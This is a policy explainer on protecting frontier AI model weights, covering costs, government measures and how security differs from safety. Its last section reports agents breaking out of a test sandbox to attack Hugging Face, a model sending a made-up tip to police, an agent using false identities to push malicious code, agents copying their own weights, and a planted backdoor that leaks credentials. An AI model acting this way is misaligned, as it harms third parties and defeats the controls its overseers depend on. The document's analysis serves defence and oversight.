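2. The Defense or Energy Department would build or fund small pilot sites for inference but not pre-training. These would test equipment, train staff and run sensitive models for government users. They could also take in a model whose importance became clear only after its training.
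3. The government would build full-scale sites with private partners. It would own them, and partnerships like those that run the Energy Department's national laboratories would operate them.

Nevo puts the cost of the third step at tens of billions of dollars but gives no total for the sprint. The figure presumably includes the ordinary cost of a very large data centre, so it doesn't show how much the security would add. A company would need to know that added cost to calculate whether to build now or wait.

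Other parts of the sprint could proceed without a new building. AI companies' code can run to billions of lines, so Nevo wants DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. Government laboratories would share some of their anti-tamper technology with chip designers. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware and software come from and identify shipping routes where someone could tamper with a delivery. The government might then stockpile critical parts, much as it stores oil.

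Nevo also wants faster ways to screen staff and, where necessary, changes to employment law, citing the rules for nuclear power as a precedent. Under these proposals, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would lead test attacks on important AI systems every three months. They would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, along with advanced state techniques that commercial testers can't replicate. Companies could benefit from these exercises long before anyone finished an SL5 site, because a successful attack would reveal weaknesses in their existing defences.

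### How much has to start now?

RAND's proposed secure inference centre weakens the argument that everything needs years of preparation. It relies on proven technologies, so an operator wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips, although designing, testing and building the site would still take time. The design would suit Nevo's pilot stage well.

But an inference centre can protect only a finished model. If a developer trains the model on ordinary servers and moves it to the secure centre afterwards, a spy may already have copied the weights. Nevo's emergency sites would have the same weakness. A developer that wants to protect its weights from a state throughout training needs a secure training site, and the chips that the SL5 Standard requires for one don't yet exist.

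Another objection is that companies may build too early and get the design wrong. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether each Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The building rules depend on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights. It is also unclear whether a company can certify its own buildings or would need government inspectors, who might demand changes.

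This risk can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. If w is the probability that the built-in features turn out to be unsuitable and the company has to pay for the later work anyway, the original rule becomes

c < p(1 − w)R

With the original costs and a p of 0.4, a 50% chance of choosing the wrong design cuts the expected saving from $0.8 billion to $0.4 billion, which is less than the $0.5 billion cost. Building in security costs more than it is expected to save once that chance exceeds 37.5%. IAPS recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with the best current practices and adding protection against states later. That would reduce the risk of committing to an untested design, but companies might finish many of their buildings before the later phases are ready.

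When companies will need SL5 is even less certain. According to IST's page on the task force, many people expect human-level AI within one to three years, but other forecasters think it is decades away. Full automation of AI research might also have smaller effects than the task force fears. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the evidence for rapid progress towards automation is stronger than the evidence that automation will greatly speed up AI development or cause severe harm. They still support some preparation if it costs little or brings clear benefits even if fully automated research proves unlikely.

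Several measures with long lead times meet that test. Agreeing on standards, tracing suppliers, designing better staff checks and telling chipmakers which features will be needed all cost little compared with a data centre. Most would also help against criminals and dishonest employees. A small inference centre could be useful to government agencies whatever happens to AI research. A full SL5 training site is much harder to justify now, because it would cost far more, the design is unsettled and its owner might not need it for decades.

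Early action matters most for sites that companies are about to build. Builders can't easily add continuous shielding to a hall full of working machines, so the owner has to decide before construction starts whether to include it or at least leave room for it. IAPS warns that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres that are not on course to withstand advanced state attacks. Some of those sites may still be in use when their owners need SL5.

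## What have governments done, and should they lead?

Most government measures on AI security are plans, advice and voluntary agreements. In early December 2026, no US federal law required developers to protect their weights to a stated level. Some American states and the European Union had passed laws that impose security duties, and Congress was considering more. People who want governments to lead argue that the public would suffer much of the harm from a theft, so companies shouldn't decide alone how much protection to buy. Critics worry that government leadership would slow research and give officials too much control over AI.

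### Eight kinds of measure

The table gives one example of each main way in which governments can influence AI security.

| What the government does | Example | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets standards | NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres | Published for comment in July 2026 | No |
| Shares intelligence | The September 2026 warning by three US agencies about distillation | Published | No |
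| Vets staff | S. 5601, a bill to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet employees | In a Senate committee | It would bind those suppliers |
| Tests defences | An official audit of weight security, part of a House AI bill | Proposed | It would bind the auditors |
| Buys only from secure suppliers | China FIREWALL Act, a bill against government use of Chinese open-weight models | In a House committee | It would bind government agencies |
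| Funds research | An order to look for grants that could pay for AI tools that find software flaws | In force since June 2026 | It binds officials |
| Licenses exports | The Commerce Department's licence requirement for two Anthropic models | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | It bound Anthropic for 18 days |
| Imposes duties by law | Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Yes |

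Of the measures in this table, only the Illinois law gives developers a lasting legal duty concerning their weights. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would carry out the audit, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The audit could show legislators how well companies protect their weights, but it couldn't by itself make a company fix anything. The purchasing ban would keep Chinese open-weight models, and software that relies on them, out of federal agencies, according to MeriTalk. That might protect agencies from tampered-with models, but it wouldn't make American weights harder to steal.

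### The Action Plan and Executive Order 14409

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data-centre standards under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", according to Ernest Chiang's copy of the contents list. A standard written for those sites wouldn't automatically apply to a company's own data centre. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports that White House officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. NIST's draft arrived at the end of that period.

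Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But none of its instructions requires a company to secure its weights. The order mainly deals with the harm capable models could do to other people's computers. It directs agencies to strengthen their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials can share information about software flaws and fix them.

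The order also creates a secret benchmark. The NSA uses it to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Unlike RAND's security benchmarks, it measures what a model can do rather than how well the model is protected. The score could still help security by identifying models whose theft would be especially dangerous.

Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this arrangement authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Officials finished the detailed framework in early August 2026 but didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that officials would hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail, and that even the developer's staff might have only limited access. If so, the framework protects models,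 but only while the government is reviewing them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

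None of the four commitments mentions theft of weights. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is about models that misbehave, for example by hacking into systems "in unintended ways". An auditor could reasonably look at weight security too, since a thief could remove the company's controls on the model. But the Accord doesn't require this. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

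The companies have since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Nobody can fine a company that misses these dates.

In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the group has already told AI companies to report incidents. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) adds that Clayton may let the industry form its own body to write safety and security standards.

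Two other federal efforts deal with security more directly. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists measures such as outside audits and strict limits on network connections, and notes a warning about agents that copy model weights. The Justice Department has formed a task force to coordinate cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign states. Prosecutors can only punish thieves who are caught, and it may never be possible to arrest a foreign intelligence officer.

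### The export order against Anthropic

The government's most forceful action began on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic requiring an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. Ten days earlier, the executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing under its framework. Reuters saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, and *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), a letter from Congress to Lutnick, also confirms the requirement.

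Officials feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government believed someone had found a way round the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic had released it three days before the letter.

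The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to reverse the decision. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew it for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

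The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet wasn't an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

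Export licensing is a poor defence against theft. A licence requirement can stop a developer from sending weights to a badly protected data centre abroad, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing them. The government already had a rule for exporting weights, issued in January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. The June order showed that officials could take a model out of public use within hours. They acted because of how foreigners might use the model, and the order did nothing to protect its weights.

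### What Illinois will require

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff.

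The Illinois law's duty on model weights probably begins on 1 January 2028. The bill that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the framework duty on that date, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* instead gives 1 January 2027, the date the law takes effect. From January 2027 developers will have to register and disclose their main owners, and the law will protect employees who report dangers.

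The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply by promising protection only against criminals and keeping that promise. It might have a reason to promise little, because it can be fined for breaking its own framework. Annual independent audits, which the similar laws in California and New York don't require, will at least check whether companies do what they have promised.

A theft that causes no physical harm might also go unreported. The text the senate passed counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that found a foreign agency had copied its best model would have no clear duty to report the theft within 72 hours, the deadline for critical safety incidents. If it didn't report the theft, officials would lose the chance to warn other developers that the same agency might be targeting them.

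The penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company could save $100 million a year by neglecting its framework, the fine alone wouldn't deter it, though a damaging audit or lawsuit might.

### Four bills in Congress

None of the four federal bills below had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors may have to start again.

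| Bill | What it would require | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 (Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act) | Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report their security measures and incidents | Sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee after its introduction on 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers meet federal minimum requirements, undergo audits and report weight theft | Sent to two House committees on 23 July |
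| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST writes voluntary standards against distillation | Sent to the House science committee after its introduction on 22 October |
| American AI Security Act | Developers let the NSA review powerful models before release | Sent to two House committees after its introduction on 10 November |

S. 5601 relies on the Pentagon's power as a customer. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill covers suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they, or the developers of the models they use, spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These suppliers would report how they vet staff, control access, check their supply chains and prevent the theft of weights. They would confirm this information every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill sets no minimum standard for these defences, but a Pentagon buyer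 could still use the reports to reject a supplier with weak ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) goes furthest on protecting weights. It treats any unauthorised access to a leading model's weights as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including the part on protecting weights. Officials could therefore demand real protection, whereas Illinois lets each company choose its own.

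Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the bill's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. The company that saved $100 million by ignoring its framework would lose all of that within 100 days if regulators noticed and imposed the full amount. The largest developers would also have to hire government-licensed assessors with continuing access to their records. However, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties in the same areas, even if the federal minimum turned out weak. The summary names the Illinois law as a target.

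The AI Cyber Defense Act addresses the copying of AI models through their answers. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have 180 days to begin talks with industry and would have to publish its standards within a year of finishing them. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing, so the work could take years, and companies could ignore the result.

The American AI Security Act is narrower than its name suggests. It would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. The review would not assess whether someone could steal the weights before release, which might happen while the model is still waiting for approval.

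### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and its own insiders. The code lists measures such as tracking every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypting those weights, vetting staff who might gain access to them, and having outsiders test the defences.

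A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still obey the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, far more than the Illinois maximum. But "adequate" is vague, and the code doesn't clearly demand protection against the most capable states. Much will depend on how strictly the European Commission interprets it.

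Britain has relied on advice. Its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, sets out 13 voluntary principles for protecting AI systems from design to disposal. The code covers ordinary AI products as well as leading models, and it sets no special level of protection for the weights that a foreign state would most want.

Since 2020 China's list of restricted exports has included some AI techniques, such as those for recommending content to individual users, and companies need official permission to transfer them abroad. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. The export list is binding law, but the travel advice was not published, so it is hard to know how many people it covers or what happens to those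 who ignore it.

Travel limits can reduce the risk that a foreign agency will approach a researcher at a conference. They also stop honest researchers from learning from foreign colleagues, and might persuade some to leave before the rules tighten. A democratic government would find it harder to impose similar limits on private employees, although it already restricts people with security clearances.

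### The case for government leadership

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. The main economic reason is that a company bears only part of the loss from a theft, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention.

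Making companies pay for the harm and leaving them to choose their own defences would help, and it would be simpler than having officials write rules for data centres, but it wouldn't fully close the gap. A court would need proof that an attacker had used the stolen model and not an open one, and a bad enough attack could cost more than the developer was worth. A better objection to such rules concerns the size of the public loss. Open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so some of the harm might soon happen even without a theft.

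Governments also know more about attackers. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service plans to target a company, or recognise a method it has seen used against an embassy. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic representative who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

But the government can share that knowledge without taking charge. The September warning about distillation gave companies useful signs to look for and imposed no requirements. Spy agencies also have conflicting interests, because a software flaw that endangers an American developer may be one they use against foreign targets. The CIA's secret ownership of the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG is an extreme example. Supporters of government leadership can answer that a formal duty to warn developers would be more reliable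 than an agency's goodwill, but none of the four bills appears to create such a duty.

The third argument is about competition. Suppose strict security would cost each of two developers $0.5 billion a year and save each $0.8 billion in expected losses from theft. A developer that adopted it alone would also lose $1.5 billion of business to its faster rival. The table shows one developer's annual gain or loss.

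| | The rival adopts strict security | The rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The company adopts it** | Gains $0.3 billion | Loses $1.2 billion |
| **The company doesn't** | Gains $1.5 billion | No change |

The company makes more money by refusing strict security, whatever its rival does. Its rival is in the same position, so both refuse and neither gains anything. If a law made both adopt it, each would be $0.3 billion better off. Such companies might welcome the law, since it would cost them less than acting alone.

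But the two companies would end up worse off than before if a foreign competitor that doesn't have to follow the rule took more than $0.3 billion of business from each of them. The public might still benefit from fewer thefts, but the companies would have good reason to lobby against the rule. Agreements between governments could reduce this problem, though a government that hopes to steal a rival's model has little reason to help protect it.

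### What could go wrong

Strict security slows research, and nobody knows by how much. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and security slows its work by 20%. After a year, its lead would have shrunk to 9.6 months. A theft that let the rival catch up completely would eliminate the lead. On these figures, security that prevented every such theft would, on average, leave the developer further ahead only if the yearly chance of one would otherwise be above 20%. The case for the strictest rules therefore depends on the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with a stolen model, as well as on competition with other countries.

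Security rules can favour large firms because much of the cost is fixed. RAND recommends about 100 security staff at SL4, who would cost $50 million a year at an assumed $500,000 each. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold, by spending $1 billion on AI over three years, would spend 15% of its annual AI budget on that team, compared with 1.5% for a company spending $10 billion over the same period. Thresholds exempt the smallest companies, and a rule could be less demanding for those whose models are less dangerous, but an ambitious smaller developer would still have to spend the largest share of its budget on security.

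Fortune reported that some companies that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit models to the government's review. If they can't, customers may prefer closed models that seem to have official approval.

That uncertainty comes partly from secrecy. Officials have good reason to hide how a company guards its weights, since the details would help a thief, but much less reason to hide which companies may take part in a review or how to appeal a decision. Publishing those rules would do little harm to security and would help small developers plan.

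Agencies may also lack the people to do the work. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in the 2027 budget, only around 3% more than the year before, although more than $60 million would go towards filling critical posts. The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the government missed the review deadline. That protects the developer from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to licensed private assessors, whose numbers could grow faster than a government office's staff, but they would need enough independence to fail a company that was paying them.

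The most serious objection is that a government could use security powers for other purposes. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the review framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch only in July. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or secretly give a favoured political party early access.

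He gives no evidence that either has happened, and acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because of the danger or the dispute.

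Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants a law that limits this power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for imminent catastrophic risk, but would require written reasons. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. They might still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, so the limits' effect would depend on how courts interpret them.

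### Voluntary or mandatory standards?

Trump is the most powerful opponent of mandates. He described the Accord as "self-policing", and in his June order he rejected "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation. The best argument for this view is that AI security changes too quickly for legislation. For example, the SL5 Standard still doesn't set a limit on data leaving an enclave. If a law had fixed that limit in 2026, companies might have spent years building to the wrong figure. Engineers can also revise a voluntary standard in months, and companies may speak more openly about their weaknesses when they don't expect a fine.

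Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, disagrees and thinks the companies should be required to do a lot more. The companies' record supports her, because they have had RAND's benchmarks since 2024, yet in Brianna Rosen's view neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully reached SL3. Rosen expects stronger protection to have an economic cost, which helps explain why voluntary standards haven't been enough.

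The Accord doesn't solve this problem, because it sets no level of weight security for the companies to reach. It acknowledges that legislators may later want to turn its commitments into law. The case for self-policing will be stronger if the auditors find serious weaknesses in early 2027 and the companies fix them quickly, but the experiment will show very little if the companies don't publish enough for anyone to tell whether this happened.

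A mandate also doesn't have to specify every technical detail. A law could name the class of attacker a developer must be able to stop, let NIST update the controls, and require independent testers to attack the system. This would address much of the worry about outdated rules. It would also give the government less power than approving each new model would, since a company that passed the security test could release any model it liked.

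SL3 would be the most defensible minimum to require now, because experts largely agree on its controls and a company could introduce them within a year. Neither is true of SL4 or SL5, so requiring those levels now would be much harder to justify. Governments could still prepare for them, for example by placing early orders for secure chips or paying for prototypes, as Sella Nevo's proposed national programme would.

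## How does AI security differ from AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to make models behave as intended. A company can succeed at that and still fail at security, because good behaviour doesn't make a model harder to steal. It can also keep its weights safe from spies and still have a model that deceives its users. The two fields overlap when a model's own behaviour threatens the defences around it.

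### Four differences, and their limits

AI security usually deals with harm that starts with a hostile person, while AI safety usually deals with harm that starts with the system itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong answers, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. But the two fields overlap. When a customer asks a model for help with a biological weapon, the danger comes from a person, yet one of the main defences is to train the model to refuse, which is safety work.

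AI security also has more mature methods than AI safety research. Security engineers have decades of experience with encryption, access rules and intrusion detection. Safety researchers have no reliable way to read a large model's aims from its weights, so they mostly infer them from its behaviour in tests. But the strongest security level, SL5, depends on chips that aren't available yet, and a lot of safety work is routine engineering, such as running the same tests on each new version of a model. One failure of routine work was Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filter, which nobody noticed for eleven months.

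Success is easier to define in security. A security team can name the attackers it intends to stop and hire experts to imitate them. A safety team wants the model to behave well in situations that nobody has tried. Suppose testers run an agent 122 times and see no unauthorised action. If the agent really misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)¹²²

With p at 2%, that chance is about 8.5%, so the clean result doesn't rule out a 2% rate. At that rate, an agent that handled a million tasks a day could misbehave 20,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Security teams have a similar difficulty, since the lack of an alarm doesn't prove nobody has broken in.

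The two fields also rely on knowledge held by different people. Intelligence agencies and security companies know the most about attackers and keep some of that knowledge secret, while AI companies and the outside researchers they give access to know the most about how models behave. However, some people work on both. For example, the team behind *AI Security Priorities* includes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may not be trustworthy. Some projects also cover both. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts on which projects were most important, and three of the top ten deal partly with AI systems' own actions. One of them, formal verification, is meant to prevent "unaligned AI actions, such as unauthorized exfiltration".

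### Cybersecurity incidents and control incidents

Voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 draws this distinction by separating cybersecurity incidents from what the agencies call control incidents. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. A control incident originates with the AI system, when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. If the agents nearly do this, it is a "near-miss", according to the National Law Review.

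The word "uninstructed" separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents in this definition. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backup files. If a hacker had hidden an order to delete them in a web page that the agent read (prompt injection), the agencies would treat the deletion as instructed and classify it as a cybersecurity incident. If the agent deleted the files to free up space for its task, against the company's rules, it would be a control incident. The company would need to fix different things in each case, even though the damage is the same.

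A control incident can also happen without hacking. The guidance covers unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a made-up tip that went undetected for 72 days after one of Anthropic's models sent it to the police in Philadelphia.

After an ordinary break-in, a company closes the gap and changes its passwords. It has to do this after a control incident too, but the same agent may look for another gap. The agencies therefore advise operators to pause similar agents and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the operator also has to avoid a repair that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising a model whenever it writes down a forbidden plan might teach it to stop writing down its plans. An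 ordinary incident-response team would have little experience of this safety problem.

The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for concentrating on the companies that train and test agents. Hugging Face and other victims were not training or testing agents when agents reached their systems. The author has a commercial interest in better monitoring, but the objection is reasonable because a victim has to cancel stolen passwords at once, often long before anyone knows whether a person instructed the agent.

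NIST had drawn the line differently in May. Its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separated incidents in which AI is the "object", such as theft or poisoned data, from those in which it is the "subject". The "subject" group included deliberate misuse by people as well as malfunctions, whereas the October definition excludes misuse because a person gave the instruction. NIST is still considering a separate guide to misuse and malfunctions, so the official categories may change again.

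### Five cases

The table applies the October definitions to five cases.

| Case | Where the harm starts | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a developer's weights | With a person | Yes | No |
| A customer misuses a hosted model | With a person | Only if the customer attacks a computer system | No, because the customer gave the instruction |
| A model arrives with a planted backdoor | With whoever planted it | Yes | No, because the agencies treat the model's actions as instructed |
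| An agent attacks another company unprompted | With the agent | Yes, for the company it attacks | Yes |
| An agent tries to copy its own weights unprompted | With the agent | Yes | Yes, or a near-miss if the defences hold |

Theft by a spy is the simplest case, because the model's behaviour doesn't affect it. Misuse by a customer requires both security and safety work. Security staff can look for stolen accounts and suspicious patterns of use, while safety researchers train the model to recognise harmful requests.

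A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery planted one in an open-weight Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model leaked the project's credentials. A tester who never used the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

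Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's origin before testing its behaviour. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one its developer published, but it can't help if somebody planted a backdoor by tampering with the training data before the developer signed the file. Detecting that kind of backdoor is closer to safety research, because a planted behaviour and one that arose by accident during training may look the same to a tester.

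The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of an agent attacking another company unprompted. OpenAI was testing models in an isolated environment when the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that handled software downloads and used it to reach Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The attack was a control incident for OpenAI and also an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

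Other cases are harder to classify. In a separate OpenAI test, run by the security company Irregular, the model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. The model did roughly what its operators had asked, and the main mistake was in the set-up. A better-behaved model might have detected the problem and stopped, but a correct network setting would have prevented the attack whatever the model did.

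Some agents need the internet for their work, so isolating them isn't always possible. In tests in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. This 8% rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because commercial products have more safeguards. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The agents already had permission to use the network, so a rule about who may connect would not have stopped them.

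### The model as an insider

When an AI agent tries to copy its own weights, the same system is both the source and the target of the threat. This is a cybersecurity incident because the copying would break the secrecy of the weights, and a control incident because nobody instructed the agent to do it. If a spy had tricked the agent into copying them, it would be only a cybersecurity incident. The agencies also warn about agents that run a model where nobody is monitoring it.

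A successful copy could be the start of loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous AI. The copy would still need enough chips to run on, as a stolen copy would.

Many defences work regardless of who is moving the data. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows down a model, a spy and a dishonest employee equally. The SL5 Standard's *Threat Model* calls misaligned models, meaning those whose aims differ from their developer's, "a distinct form of insider threat". It notes that defences against them overlap substantially with defences against states. But the first version of the standard contains no measures specifically for misaligned models.

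Such measures would have to account for the ways a model differs from a human insider. A company can't interview a model's former employers or deter it with prison. Requiring two approvals for a sensitive action also works badly if both approvers are copies of the same model. If two employees each have an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.01%. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so if one would approve a theft, the other probably would too, and the risk stays close to 1%. The October guidance partly addresses this by recommending that humans verify the key facts after an incident, with cross-checks by models from a different family.

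A developer also has advantages over a model that it doesn't have over its staff. It can record everything the model writes, restart it from the same point, and offer it thousands of staged opportunities to steal. These tests are useful only if the model can't tell they are staged, and safety researchers would have to show that it can't before a security team could rely on the results.

### From "safety" to "security" to "super intelligence"

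The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

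The institute continued to study badly behaved models under its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, and a year later it tested what agents did without permission. The main change was that it stopped working on some social harms, not that it replaced safety research with work on spies and stolen weights.

The American centre at NIST has had three names. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

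An order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 gave CAISI its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. It defines the term as covering whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so the centre's work isn't limited to machines cleverer than people.

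The 2026 renaming seems to have changed little else. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include writing security guidelines and making voluntary testing agreements with developers. The list begins almost word for word like the one given in 2025 by SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy.

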